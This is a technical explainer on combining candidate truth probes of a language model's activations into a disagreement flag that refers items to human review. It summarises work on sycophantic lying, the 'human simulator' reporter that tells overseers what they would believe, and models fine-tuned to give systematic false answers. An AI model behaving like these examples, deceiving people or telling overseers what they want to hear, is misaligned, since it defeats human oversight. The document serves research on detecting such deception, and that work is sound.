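# Turning disagreement among candidate truth probes into one flag

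## What candidate truth probes are and what the flag is for

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal state and scores how likely a statement is to be true. Researchers build these probes because a model's written answers don't reliably reflect the information inside it. A model that imitates human text can repeat common misconceptions, and a model that people reward for convincing answers can become more convincing without becoming more accurate. If the internal state still separates true statements from false ones, a probe may recover the correct answer when the output is wrong.

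Several probes can fit all the available evidence and still disagree on questions nobody can check. One response is to choose a single probe and trust it. Another is to keep every probe that fits the evidence and refer a question to a human whenever they disagree. No published study seems to test this second procedure from end to end on a language model. Its parts come from probe research, statistics and work on competing classifiers, and some are simple arithmetic.

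### Activations and linear probes

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or a piece of one). The list has 8,192 entries in Llama 3.3 70B, the main model studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026). A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant. The score is θ·φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is the activations on a statement x, θ is the weights and b is the constant. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then converts the score to a number between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Geometrically, θ is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it a statement lies. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a large classifier could compute the answer itself, whereas a weighted sum can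 do little more than detect something the model has already computed.

The obvious way to find the weights is to fit the probe to statements that people already know to be true or false. Logistic regression finds weights that give these known labels a high probability. The difference-in-means method is cruder. It averages the activations of the true statements and those of the false ones separately, then uses the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction.

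Probes trained on labelled examples work well on cases similar to those examples. Ying and colleagues trained probes on one kind of truth at a time (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) and found that each carried over to the other four. The same probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lying, where a model changes its answer to suit the user. Their AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random honest answer above a random dishonest one, was about 0.55, and guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so the information was available. The narrower probes lacked examples of the right kind, and nobody has such examples for questions that humans can't check.

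### Training by consistency alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

The first step is to build contrast pairs. The question "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". Exactly one of them is true, and the method does not require knowing which. The researchers run both through the model and record the activations. The most obvious difference between the texts is the final word, so the researchers subtract the average activation over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". The resulting activations should depend more on truth and less on wording.

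A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training adjusts θ and b to make a loss, a measure of badness, as small as possible. The loss has two terms. The consistency term, (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))², is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. On its own it has a useless solution, since a probe that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies it perfectly. The confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², rules that out, because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Averaged over n questions, the whole loss is

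L(θ, b) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (pᵢ⁺ + pᵢ⁻ − 1)² + min(pᵢ⁺, pᵢ⁻)² ].

A pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 0.01, and a pair with 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.25. A pair with 0.9 and 0.9, which amounts to calling both "Yes" and "No" correct, contributes 1.45. After training, the probability that the answer is "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻.

The loss L does not determine the probe's orientation, meaning which end of the score stands for "true". Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ in every pair leaves L unchanged but reverses every answer. Burns and colleagues chose the orientation that scored better on the test questions, which indirectly lets in a little label information.

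In 2022, CCS produced surprising results. It averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. When the researchers put a string of wrong answers before the question, the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall.

Later work has lowered expectations of CCS considerably. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes with one term of the loss at a time. On film reviews, the consistency term alone gave 60% accuracy and the confidence term alone 81%, against 87% for both, so the consistency term, which motivated the method, contributes less than the confidence term. They explain that the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions along which activations vary a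 lot, and in a well-made set of contrast pairs truth is often such a direction. Newer label-free methods also do better than CCS. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports 90.9% for its own method on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and 63.0% for CCS, even with the best layer and orientation chosen for CCS after the fact.

More worrying results apply to the whole family of methods. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods, and methods trained only on easy labelled questions, on data in which something other than truth stood out. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, most methods scored more than ten percentage points lower. On politicians' statements, nearly every method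 tracked political leaning, even though the prompt asked for factual correctness. None of the techniques was reliable. Researchers still build on CCS, as in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025). On this evidence, CCS is a poor way to find *the* truth direction, but it may still be a decent way to collect candidates for it, which is all that a flag based on disagreement requires.

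### Why several probes pass the same tests

Part of the reason is a shortage of data. Burns and colleagues trained on at most 600 questions per dataset, while a probe on a modern model has thousands of weights. With fewer examples than weights, many settings of the weights fit equally well. More data of the same kind rules out some of these settings, but it cannot separate two features that coincide on all data of that kind, so this second cause is harder to remove. The consistency test does not help much either, because features other than truth can also pass it.

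*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) contains a clear example. The researchers asked a model to name the topic of short texts, after a prompt in which a character called Alice answers sample questions. Alice answers correctly except on companies, which she gets wrong because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers then ran CCS from 50 random starting points. The resulting probes performed fairly well on the other topics, but on texts about companies almost half of them gave Alice's answer instead of the right one. Those probes differed from the rest only in their random starting points. Someone who could check only the other topics would have had little reason to prefer one group to the other.

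The rival feature can also occur naturally in the data. COPA is a standard dataset of questions about which of two events more plausibly caused, or followed from, a third. Schouten and Bloem ranked directions in a model's activations by how consistently they separated the two members of each COPA pair. The top direction encoded whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant, so keeping only that direction would have produced a sentiment detector. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs.

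The case that dominates the literature predates CCS. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. People train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about the scene, using examples simple enough for them to label. Two very different reporters would do well in training: a "direct translator", which converts the AI's own picture of events into human terms, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. Both give the same answer in every scene that people label correctly, so training on those scenes does not favour either. If people make labelling mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better. But if a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the camera so skilfully that no viewer would notice, the direct translator reports that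 the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

For truth probes, the corresponding pair is one candidate for "what the model takes to be true" and one for "what a human would say". Researchers are still working on this problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) starts from the same two reporters, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) treats the problem formally.

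*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on which candidate training tends to find. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" did. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could track either the correct answer or what the model will output, because the two are the same there. They differ on Bob's prompts. The best labelled probe, trained on Alice's easy questions, recovered 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance on Bob's hard ones, while CCS recovered 54%. This is encouraging for labelled probes, but the researchers could tell which candidate each probe had found because they had built the errors themselves, and nobody can tell in the situation that matters.

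### Listing the candidates and choosing one

In December 2022 Collin Burns, first author of the CCS paper, proposed a solution. Burns expected a language model to represent only a few truth-like features, meaning features that behave consistently under negation. A model benefits from tracking whether a claim is true and whether people would believe it, but seldom from tracking whether one particular celebrity would. If there are only a few such features, one can list them by repeating the search, each time requiring a new probe that does not correlate with the earlier ones. One feature on the list should be what the model takes to be true, and the remaining task is to identify which one.

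Picking one candidate from k takes log₂ k bits of information, or the answers to that many well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Two candidates need one bit and 1,024 need ten. Burns had in mind one to three bits, and suggested a way to get one without labels when the rival probe tracks human opinion. The test uses hard questions on which people have no view. A probe for "what a human would say" should hover near 50% on them, while a probe for the model's own belief should be confident if the model knows the answer. The test would mislead on questions where people are confidently wrong, but whoever runs it can leave those out.

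Critics attacked the premise that the list is short. Farquhar and colleagues point out that representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that each set is consistent enough to look like truth. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, found more than twenty mutually orthogonal probes of similar accuracy, which makes "a few bits" look optimistic. Choosing one probe is also a problem in itself, because if the last bit is wrong, the system follows the wrong probe on every item where the candidates differ, and nothing in its output reveals the error.

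### Keeping the candidates and flagging their disagreements

The flag uses the first half of Burns's proposal and drops the second. A candidate is any truth probe not yet ruled out as the one that tracks what the model takes to be true. Every candidate scores each item. If they agree closely enough, the system gives the reported answer, which by default is the majority's answer. Otherwise, it flags the item, and nobody uses the reported answer until a human has looked at the item.

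If the set contains the right candidate, then whenever all the candidates agree, their answer is also the right candidate's answer, even if we don't know which candidate that is. This follows from the definitions. But if the right candidate is missing, the others may agree only because they share an error. The right candidate also tracks only what the *model* represents as true, so all the candidates can agree on a wrong answer where the model is mistaken.

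Probes can also be pooled to try to get a single better answer, rather than used to flag disagreement. Canavan and colleagues combined many label-free predictors in the hope that one of them was right, and found that this helped only in part. A weighted vote can override a correct minority of probes, but a flag only has to detect that the minority exists.

The most similar method in probe research is an anomaly detector by Mallen and colleagues. It joins one probe's outputs from every layer of the model into a single pattern and measures how far that pattern is from those on trusted easy questions. It distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The detector flags prompts without choosing an answer, but it responds to unusual patterns rather than to disagreement between candidate probes.

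Judging a flag requires trusted labels, which are true-or-false verdicts that people have checked and are willing to rely on. Each item with a trusted label falls into one of four cells.

| | Reported answer correct | Reported answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Flag** | False alarm | Error caught |
| **No flag** | Correct answer goes through | Miss |

For a flagged item, the "reported answer" is the one the system would have given without the flag. When the candidates split evenly, there is no majority, so the designer has to choose a fallback in advance, such as the answer of the candidate with the best record on trusted labels.

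Suppose the reported answer is right on 900 of 1,000 items. A flag that fires on 45 of the 900 correct items and 60 of the 100 wrong ones has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40%. People have to review 105 items, and 40 wrong answers go through unseen. A stricter flag would let fewer wrong answers through but send more items to people. They won't be able to settle the answer on some flagged items either, but they can still decline to act on it, which is valuable when the alternative is a confident mistake.

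Turning this into a working flag means settling the following, roughly in this order:

1. how to put the candidates' scores on a common scale, orientation included, so that 0.9 from one means the same as 0.9 from another;
2. what counts as disagreement: any split between "true" and "false", the size of the minority, or the distance between the highest and lowest probability;
3. how to allow for the number of candidates, since each extra one is another chance of a false alarm;
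4. which candidates get a vote and which to remove beforehand;
5. what to do when there are too many candidates to list;
6. where to set the threshold when trusted labels are few;
7. how to divide those labels among the steps that need them.

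## Putting the probes on a common scale before comparing them

Two probes can read the same information from a model and still give different answers. One may have "true" and "false" swapped, use a different cutoff between them, or give more extreme scores throughout. These disagreements are unrelated to whether the answer is right, but they would still trigger the flag.

One formula covers all three faults. Write s for a probe's raw score, θ·φ(x) + b, and suppose the correct probability of "true" is σ(a·s + c) for some constants a and c. The orientation is wrong if a is negative, the cut-off is in the wrong place if c is not zero, and the scale is off if |a| is not 1. Plenty of trusted labels would be enough to estimate a and c for every candidate, but labels are scarce, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from unlabelled items first.

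### Orientation

Suppose two probes are each right on 80% of items and make their errors independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items. If one probe's answers are reversed, they agree on only 32%. Agreement on unlabelled items is therefore enough to show whether two probes point the same way. In practice, one picks a reference probe and flips every other probe whose scores correlate negatively with it. Correlating scores is safer than counting matching answers, because a bad cut-off changes the answers but not the correlation.

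Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, proved a general version for classifiers of any kind with independent errors. If each answer is +1 or −1, the covariance between classifiers i and j is

(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − β²),

where πᵢ is the average of classifier i's accuracy on true items and on false ones, and β is the share of true items minus the share of false ones. Reversing every classifier at once changes the sign of both brackets and leaves the product as it was. Unlabelled data can therefore settle all the orientations except for one shared bit. Parisi and colleagues settle that bit by assuming that most classifiers beat chance. This is reasonable for classifiers trained on labels, but a probe trained without labels is as likely to come out backwards as not. *Unsupervised Evaluation and Weighted Aggregation of Ranked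 Predictions* (2018) applies similar reasoning to rankings instead of yes-or-no answers.

Probes on the same model do not make independent errors. Shared errors do no harm here because they only raise agreement, but errors on different items are a problem because they lower it. Two probes with accuracies p and q must agree on at least a fraction p + q − 1 of the items, so two that are each more than 75% accurate always agree on more than half, while two at 70% could agree on as few as 40%.

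A candidate that tracks something unrelated to truth is harder to orient. Parisi and colleagues also analysed a "cartel", a group of classifiers aimed at a different target. The covariance between a cartel member and a classifier aimed at the truth shrinks to zero as the cartel's target becomes unrelated to the truth. Human opinion matches the truth on most ordinary questions, so a probe for human opinion is easy to orient against the others. A probe for pleasantness may not correlate with them at all, and would then need its own labels.

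The simplest way to settle the shared bit is to check a probe against n trusted labels and flip it if it gets most of them wrong. The binomial distribution gives the chance that this orients the probe wrongly:

| Probe's accuracy | 9 labels | 25 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 15% |
| 70% | 10% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |

Orienting ten 70%-accurate candidates separately with nine labels leaves, on average, one candidate backwards, and it disagrees with the others on most items. Aligning the candidates by their correlations first avoids this, but then one shared bit sets the direction of them all. A mistake in that bit is worse because it reverses every candidate together. They still agree exactly as often as before, so the flag stays off while most of the reported answers are wrong. This bit therefore warrants more labels than any other orientation decision.

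Burns and colleagues point out that conjunctions could in principle identify a probe's "true" side without labels. If a probe puts statement A on one side and statement B on the other, one of them is false, so "A and B" is false too. The side where the probe puts the conjunction must then be the "false" side. This only works if the probe handles conjunctions properly, so it is better as a check on the labels than as a replacement for them.

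### Why the labels must include negations

A probe can also score true statements above false ones for some kinds of sentence and below them for others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

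*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) found that true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and another when they are negated. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) shows how to calculate the directions from four versions of each fact. Subtracting the average activations of false affirmative statements from those of true ones gives t_A, and doing the same for negated statements gives t_N. The sum t_A + t_N is the general truth direction, t_G, which separates true from false statements of both kinds. The difference t_A − t_N is the polarity-dependent direction, t_P, which classifies affirmative statements correctly but reverses on negated ones.

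Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations each direction explains. At layer 7 the figures were about 0.38 for t_P and 0.1 for t_G. At layer 12 both were about 0.33, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P.

If all the trusted labels are on affirmative statements, a probe along t_P can classify every one correctly, and its orientation will look settled. But on an even mix of affirmative and negated statements, it is right half the time in either orientation. The labels used for orientation must therefore include negations, and it is best to score the two groups separately. If the probe needs opposite orientations for the two groups, flipping it won't help. Negations of clear-cut statements need no separate labeling, since if "Paris is in France" is true, "Paris is not in France" is false.

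Comparing a probe's outputs on a statement and its negation is also a useful check, and it needs no labels. A truth probe should give opposite outputs for the two, while a probe along t_P gives the same output for both. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* bases a consistency measure for CCS probes on a similar idea.

More capable models seem to have less of this problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But a probe that beats chance can still be wrong often, and a probe on a late layer can still misjudge negations. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*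 (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) examined the most confident errors of a medical probe at layer 29 of Llama-3-8B. Seven of the 32 errors it counted were correct negated statements that the probe rejected. One of these, that bromocriptine was "not likely to be the causative agent", scored 0.000.

### Cut-offs

The intercept b determines where a probe switches from "false" to "true". It does not affect how the probe ranks statements, so a ranking measure such as AUROC cannot detect a wrong intercept.

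Suppose probe A gives 1,000 items raw scores spread evenly from −5 to 5, and probe B's score is always half of A's, minus 1. The two probes rank the items identically and contain the same information. If a positive score means "true", A labels 500 items true, while B labels only the 300 where A's score is above 2. The probes therefore disagree on 200 items. Subtracting each probe's median score (0 for A and −1 for B) removes all 200 disagreements.

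| Item's position in the ranking | Probability from A | Probability from B | B after aligning the cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| 60th percentile | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 90th percentile | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

The gaps that remain in the last column come from the difference in scale.

Cut-offs go wrong in practice for several reasons, one of which is centring. Poulis and colleagues use no intercept and subtract the average training activation instead, which puts the cut-off at the average score. That works if half the statements are true. But suppose 90% are true, and true statements score around +1 and false ones around −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average score is then 0.8, so the cut-off puts about a third of the true statements on the "false" side.

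A probe's scores can also be wrong because the base rate, the share of statements that are true, differs between training and use. A probe trained on an even mix may correctly give a statement a probability of 0.8, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 10% of statements are true where people use the probe, the odds must be multiplied by 1/9, and the probability falls to 0.31. Two probes trained at different base rates can disagree for this reason alone. When the base rates in training and use are both known, this adjustment corrects the scores without any labels. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) simulated base-rate changes caused by discarding examples of the more common class, and this kind of direct correction worked best.

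A probe's best cut-off can also shift with writing style. Mishra and colleagues took 500 medical exam questions and had a language model rewrite each one, with a right and a wrong answer, in four styles. They trained probes on the textbook style and looked for the cut-off that best separated right from wrong answers in each style. For Llama-3-8B it was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' language, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on colloquial text. The ranking held up much better, with AUROC falling from 0.81 to between 0.68 and 0.73. The swings in the cut-off are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the best layer separately for each style and picked the cut-offs on the test items, but a cut-off set on one style still can't be relied on for another.

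Unlabelled items can be used to align the probes' cut-offs. Burns and colleagues used them to shift the cut-off for a model's direct answers until half the answers fell on each side, which raised accuracy by about 5% on average. The same method works for a set of probes, with each cut-off set so that every probe classifies the same share of items as true.

The share of true items used to set the cut-offs has to be about right. If 30% of the items are true but every cut-off is at the median, each candidate will wrongly call at least 20% of the items true. Candidates that rank the items alike will make the same mistakes, so disagreement won't flag them. A random sample of 25 trusted labels estimates the share with a standard error of about nine percentage points. This is rough, but the same estimate can be used for every candidate.

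### Platt scaling

The standard way to correct scale and cut-off together is Platt scaling, which replaces the raw score with

P(true | s) = σ(a·s + c),

and chooses a and c to give the trusted labels the highest possible probability. The goal is calibration: of the statements that get a probability of 0.8, 80% should be true.

The input s should be a log-odds score, not a probability. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, makes this point, and *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains that using log-odds lets an already calibrated score pass through unchanged, with a = 1 and c = 0. A linear probe's raw score, before the sigmoid, is already on the log-odds scale, so it can be used directly.

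Platt scaling becomes unstable when labels are few. If every true item scores above every false one, increasing the slope a always improves the fit, and the fitted probabilities approach 0 and 1. With three true and three false labels, even a probe whose scores are unrelated to truth will separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

To keep the fit finite, Platt replaces the targets 1 and 0 with (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of true and false labels, as Lin, Lin and Weng explain in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*. With five labels of each kind, the targets are 0.86 and 0.14. The number of labels then strongly affects how confident the probe appears. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that Platt scaling is calibrated under certain conditions,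 but only in the limit of a large set of held-out labels.

The most relevant measurements come from Mishra and colleagues, who used expected calibration error. This metric groups items by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the actual share of true items. Across four models and four styles, the mean error was 0.341 for raw scores and 0.135 after Platt scaling with about 100 labelled texts. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method that can fit any non-decreasing step function, only reduced the error to 0.234, probably because it overfitted. An error of 0.135 is still large for comparing probes. If two candidates are off by that much in opposite directions, their probabilities differ by 0.27 without any real disagreement. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a lower error of 0.072 for a linear probe after Platt scaling.

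The type of probe also matters. Bao and colleagues compared logistic regression, a small neural network, a difference-in-means probe and a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. They trained all four on simple factual statements and tested them on exam and trivia questions. The support vector machine had the best accuracy and calibration, but it was the only one they Platt-scaled, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from the probe itself. Its cut-off was still too lenient on the trivia questions, where it classified 80% of a model's sampled answers as true when 55% were correct.

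### Percentile ranks

A rank transform needs no labels. It replaces each score with its percentile among a reference set of unlabelled items, so a statement that outscores 60% of them gets 0.60. This removes any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, so probes A and B from the example above end up with identical scores. *TruthTorchLM* (2025), a software library that puts many kinds of truth score on a common range, includes a cruder alternative, min-max normalisation, which sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. A single extreme item can distort that scale, but it barely affects percentiles.

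The drawback is that a percentile is not a probability. A probe that carries no information about truth still spreads its items evenly from 0 to 1, and the highest-ranked item in a set where every item is false gets a percentile close to 1. Percentiles therefore require a separate source for the base rate, as the cut-offs do.

Choosing the reference set is also difficult. Recomputing the percentiles on the hard questions themselves forces every candidate probe to label the same share of them true. This can hide a real difference, such as a probe for human opinion labeling far more of them true than the others do. Fixing the percentiles on ordinary items avoids this, but the results on medical writing suggest that fixed scales fail when the style changes. A reasonable compromise is to use ordinary items written in the same style as the hard questions.

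With a few dozen labels, percentile ranks are probably safer, and the labels can be used to orient the probes and estimate the base rate. Platt scaling becomes more attractive with a few hundred labels, if enough remain to set the threshold later.

Neither method can fix a probe that no longer ranks well. When Mishra and colleagues moved their probes to a different medical exam, AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.60, and rewriting the questions in the style of the original exam made almost no difference. Probes this weak will keep disagreeing however carefully one aligns their scales. Those disagreements are a good reason to involve a human, because the probes are close to guessing.

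## Sign disagreement, vote shares and probability gaps

Once the candidates share a scale, the flag needs a rule that turns their probabilities into a yes or no. Candidates can give opposite answers, or the same answer with very different confidence, and measures of disagreement differ mainly in how they treat these two cases. Most of the measures come from research on predictive multiplicity, where several models are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individual cases. That research mainly concerns decisions like lending, hiring and medical treatment. Its models usually predict the same target and differ by chance, whereas truth probes may track different things.

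*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates how much such probes can disagree. In its experiment, a prompt tells a language model a secret bit (0 or 1), which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a probe trained only on those trials could track either. Jayabahu compared two such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one fitted under a reference prompt and the other refitted under a different one. Both were right on every held-out ally trial. On the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, so they ranked the trials in nearly opposite orders. With well-placed cut-offs, these probes would agree on every ally trial and give opposite answers on most rival trials, which is the pattern a flag needs. The choice of disagreement measure matters more in most real cases,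 which are less clear-cut.

### Counting votes

Write pᵢ for the probability of "true" that candidate i gives an item, and k for the number of candidates. A candidate votes "true" if pᵢ is at least 0.5 and "false" otherwise. Sign disagreement means that both answers get at least one vote:

min pᵢ < 0.5 ≤ max pᵢ.

This rule depends only on the cut-offs, so it still works when the probes' scales are unreliable. However, it treats a 19-to-1 vote the same as a 10-to-10 vote.

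The conflict ratio does take the division into account. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define it as

c = min(n_true, n_false) / k,

where n_true and n_false are the numbers of votes for each answer. It runs from 0, when the vote is unanimous, to 0.5, when it is evenly split. They argue that reporting it for individual people would help companies meet the accuracy provisions of the EU's AI Act. A flag based on the ratio fires when c exceeds a threshold. A threshold of zero gives the sign rule again, while a threshold of 0.2 with ten candidates ignores a minority of one or two.

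Some researchers instead use pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of models that vote differently. It equals 2c(1 − c)·k/(k − 1), which rises with c, so for a fixed number of candidates it ranks items in the same order as the conflict ratio.

The conflict ratio has a clear meaning when the voters are a random sample of models with the same target, but even then it depends on how one builds the sample. Frohnapfel and colleagues created data in which half the points lay in a region with random labels, so a representative set of models should split evenly there. They trained 10,000 decision trees on the same 8,000 examples, and these trees showed far too little conflict. Just 200 trees, each trained on a different random resample of 800 examples, came much closer to the expected level of conflict.

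Vote shares among truth probes are harder to interpret. For example, almost half of Farquhar and colleagues' 50 CCS probes matched the character Alice's wrong answers about companies. That share measures how often the search ends at Alice's opinion, not the probability that she is right. Choosing the search's starting points differently could have made the share 10% or 90%.

The correct probe may also be heavily outnumbered. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated existing probes on answers that either matched or contradicted the model's default beliefs. Most had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on one test, but some of these fell below chance on a variant of it. On a further test of whether probes track compliance, every existing probe except one was below chance, and that one had been backwards all along. A vote among those probes would have leaned the wrong way, with few probes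 disagreeing. Adding one good probe would have triggered the sign rule but left the conflict ratio low.

### Measuring distance

Votes also discard confidence. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun, 2022) gives an example of two classifiers that have nearly the same accuracy and make identical yes-or-no predictions. But for one person, the first estimates a risk of 9.3% and the second 40%. If these were risks of default on a loan, the difference could easily change its terms.

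To capture such differences, Watson-Daniels and colleagues define the viable prediction range, which runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any sufficiently accurate model gives an item. For a list of candidate probes, the width of this range is the probability gap:

gap = max pᵢ − min pᵢ.

They also measure the largest deviation from a baseline model, max |pᵢ − p₀|, where p₀ is the baseline's probability. A prediction counts as conflicting if this deviation reaches a threshold δ, which the user chooses for the application. For truth probes, the natural baseline is the candidate with the best record on trusted labels. If the baseline is one of the candidates, the largest deviation is always between half the gap and the whole gap. For example, if the baseline gives 0.5 and two other candidates give 0.1 and 0.9, the largest deviation is 0.4, half the gap of 0.8. This measure therefore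 makes most sense when the system reports the baseline's answer and the user wants to know whether another candidate would have given a different one.

Ambiguity is the share of items on which at least one competing model differs from the baseline by δ or more, which is also the share that a flag based on deviation sends to people. Discrepancy is the largest share of items on which any *single* competitor differs by that much. If three competitors each do so on a different 5% of items, ambiguity is 15% and discrepancy is 5%. Discrepancy is more relevant to Burns's plan of choosing one probe, because it limits how many items would change by δ or more if a competitor replaced the baseline.

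Standard deviation uses every candidate instead of only the two extremes. With p̄ as the average probability, it is

s = √[(1/k) Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄)²].

For two candidates, the standard deviation of the probabilities is half the gap, so it adds no information. With more candidates, it shrinks as more of them agree, even if the gap stays the same. Two probes at 0.95 and 0.08 have a gap of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.44. With nine probes at 0.95 and one at 0.08, the standard deviation falls to 0.26, and with 99 against one it falls to 0.09. A threshold on standard deviation will therefore tend to miss a single probe that disagrees with the rest of a large set.

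The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure from information theory, has the same weakness. It is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the candidates' entropies:

JS = H(p̄) − (1/k) Σᵢ H(pᵢ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy H measures uncertainty, from 0 bits for a certain answer to 1 bit for an even chance. The divergence is therefore large when the candidates are individually confident but uncertain as a group, which is close to what a flag should detect. However, it gives extra weight to differences near 0 and 1, where probabilities are also hard to calibrate with few labels. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.99) both have a gap of 0.10, and neither gap changes the answer, but the divergence is 0.007 for the pair near the cut-off and 0.037, about five times as large, for the two confident "true" votes.

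### The gap as a probability of asking for help

The probability gap also appears in work on imitation learning, where an AI learns by copying a demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that sometimes hands a decision back to the demonstrator. It keeps a set of plausible models of what the demonstrator would do, each of which gives every possible action a probability. The imitator takes an action with the *smallest* probability that any of these models gives it. When the models disagree, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability:

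θ = 1 − Σₐ minᵢ πᵢ(a),

where πᵢ(a) is the probability that model i gives action a.

Now replace the models with candidate probes, and the actions with the two answers "true" and "false". The smallest probability of "true" is min pᵢ. The smallest probability of "false" is 1 − max pᵢ, since the candidate that gives "true" the most gives "false" the least. Therefore

θ = 1 − min pᵢ − (1 − max pᵢ) = max pᵢ − min pᵢ.

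With two possible answers, the imitator's chance of asking for help equals the probability gap, regardless of the number of candidates. This does not hold for three or more answers, where each answer has its own range.

The imitator's rule guarantees that the system's probability of giving an answer unaided never exceeds the probability the right candidate assigns to that answer, provided the right candidate is in the set. Suppose two candidates assign "true" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.08. The system would answer "true" with probability 0.08, answer "false" with probability 0.05 and ask a human otherwise. If the candidate at 0.08 is the right one, the system has an 8% chance of wrongly answering "true". The rule needs no threshold, which is useful when labels are scarce, but the system asks for help at random, so it could treat the same item differently on two occasions.

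A fixed threshold τ avoids the randomness and gives a different guarantee. If the gap is at most τ, every candidate is within τ of the right one. So if any candidate gives 0.5 + τ or more, the right candidate must also vote "true". For example, with a threshold of 0.3, if one candidate gives 0.85 on an unflagged item, the right candidate must give at least 0.55.

Cohen and colleagues also simulated their imitator with about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 20 runs, it asked for help on about 487 of 32,768 steps on average, and none of its simulated clients left because of poor recommendations. It asks less often over time because it learns from the demonstrator's actions which models to take less seriously. A fixed list of probes will improve this way only if people use their verdicts on flagged items to remove candidate probes.

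### Four items compared

The following table compares the measures on four items with two probes each.

| Item | Probabilities | Opposite votes? | Gap | Standard deviation | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
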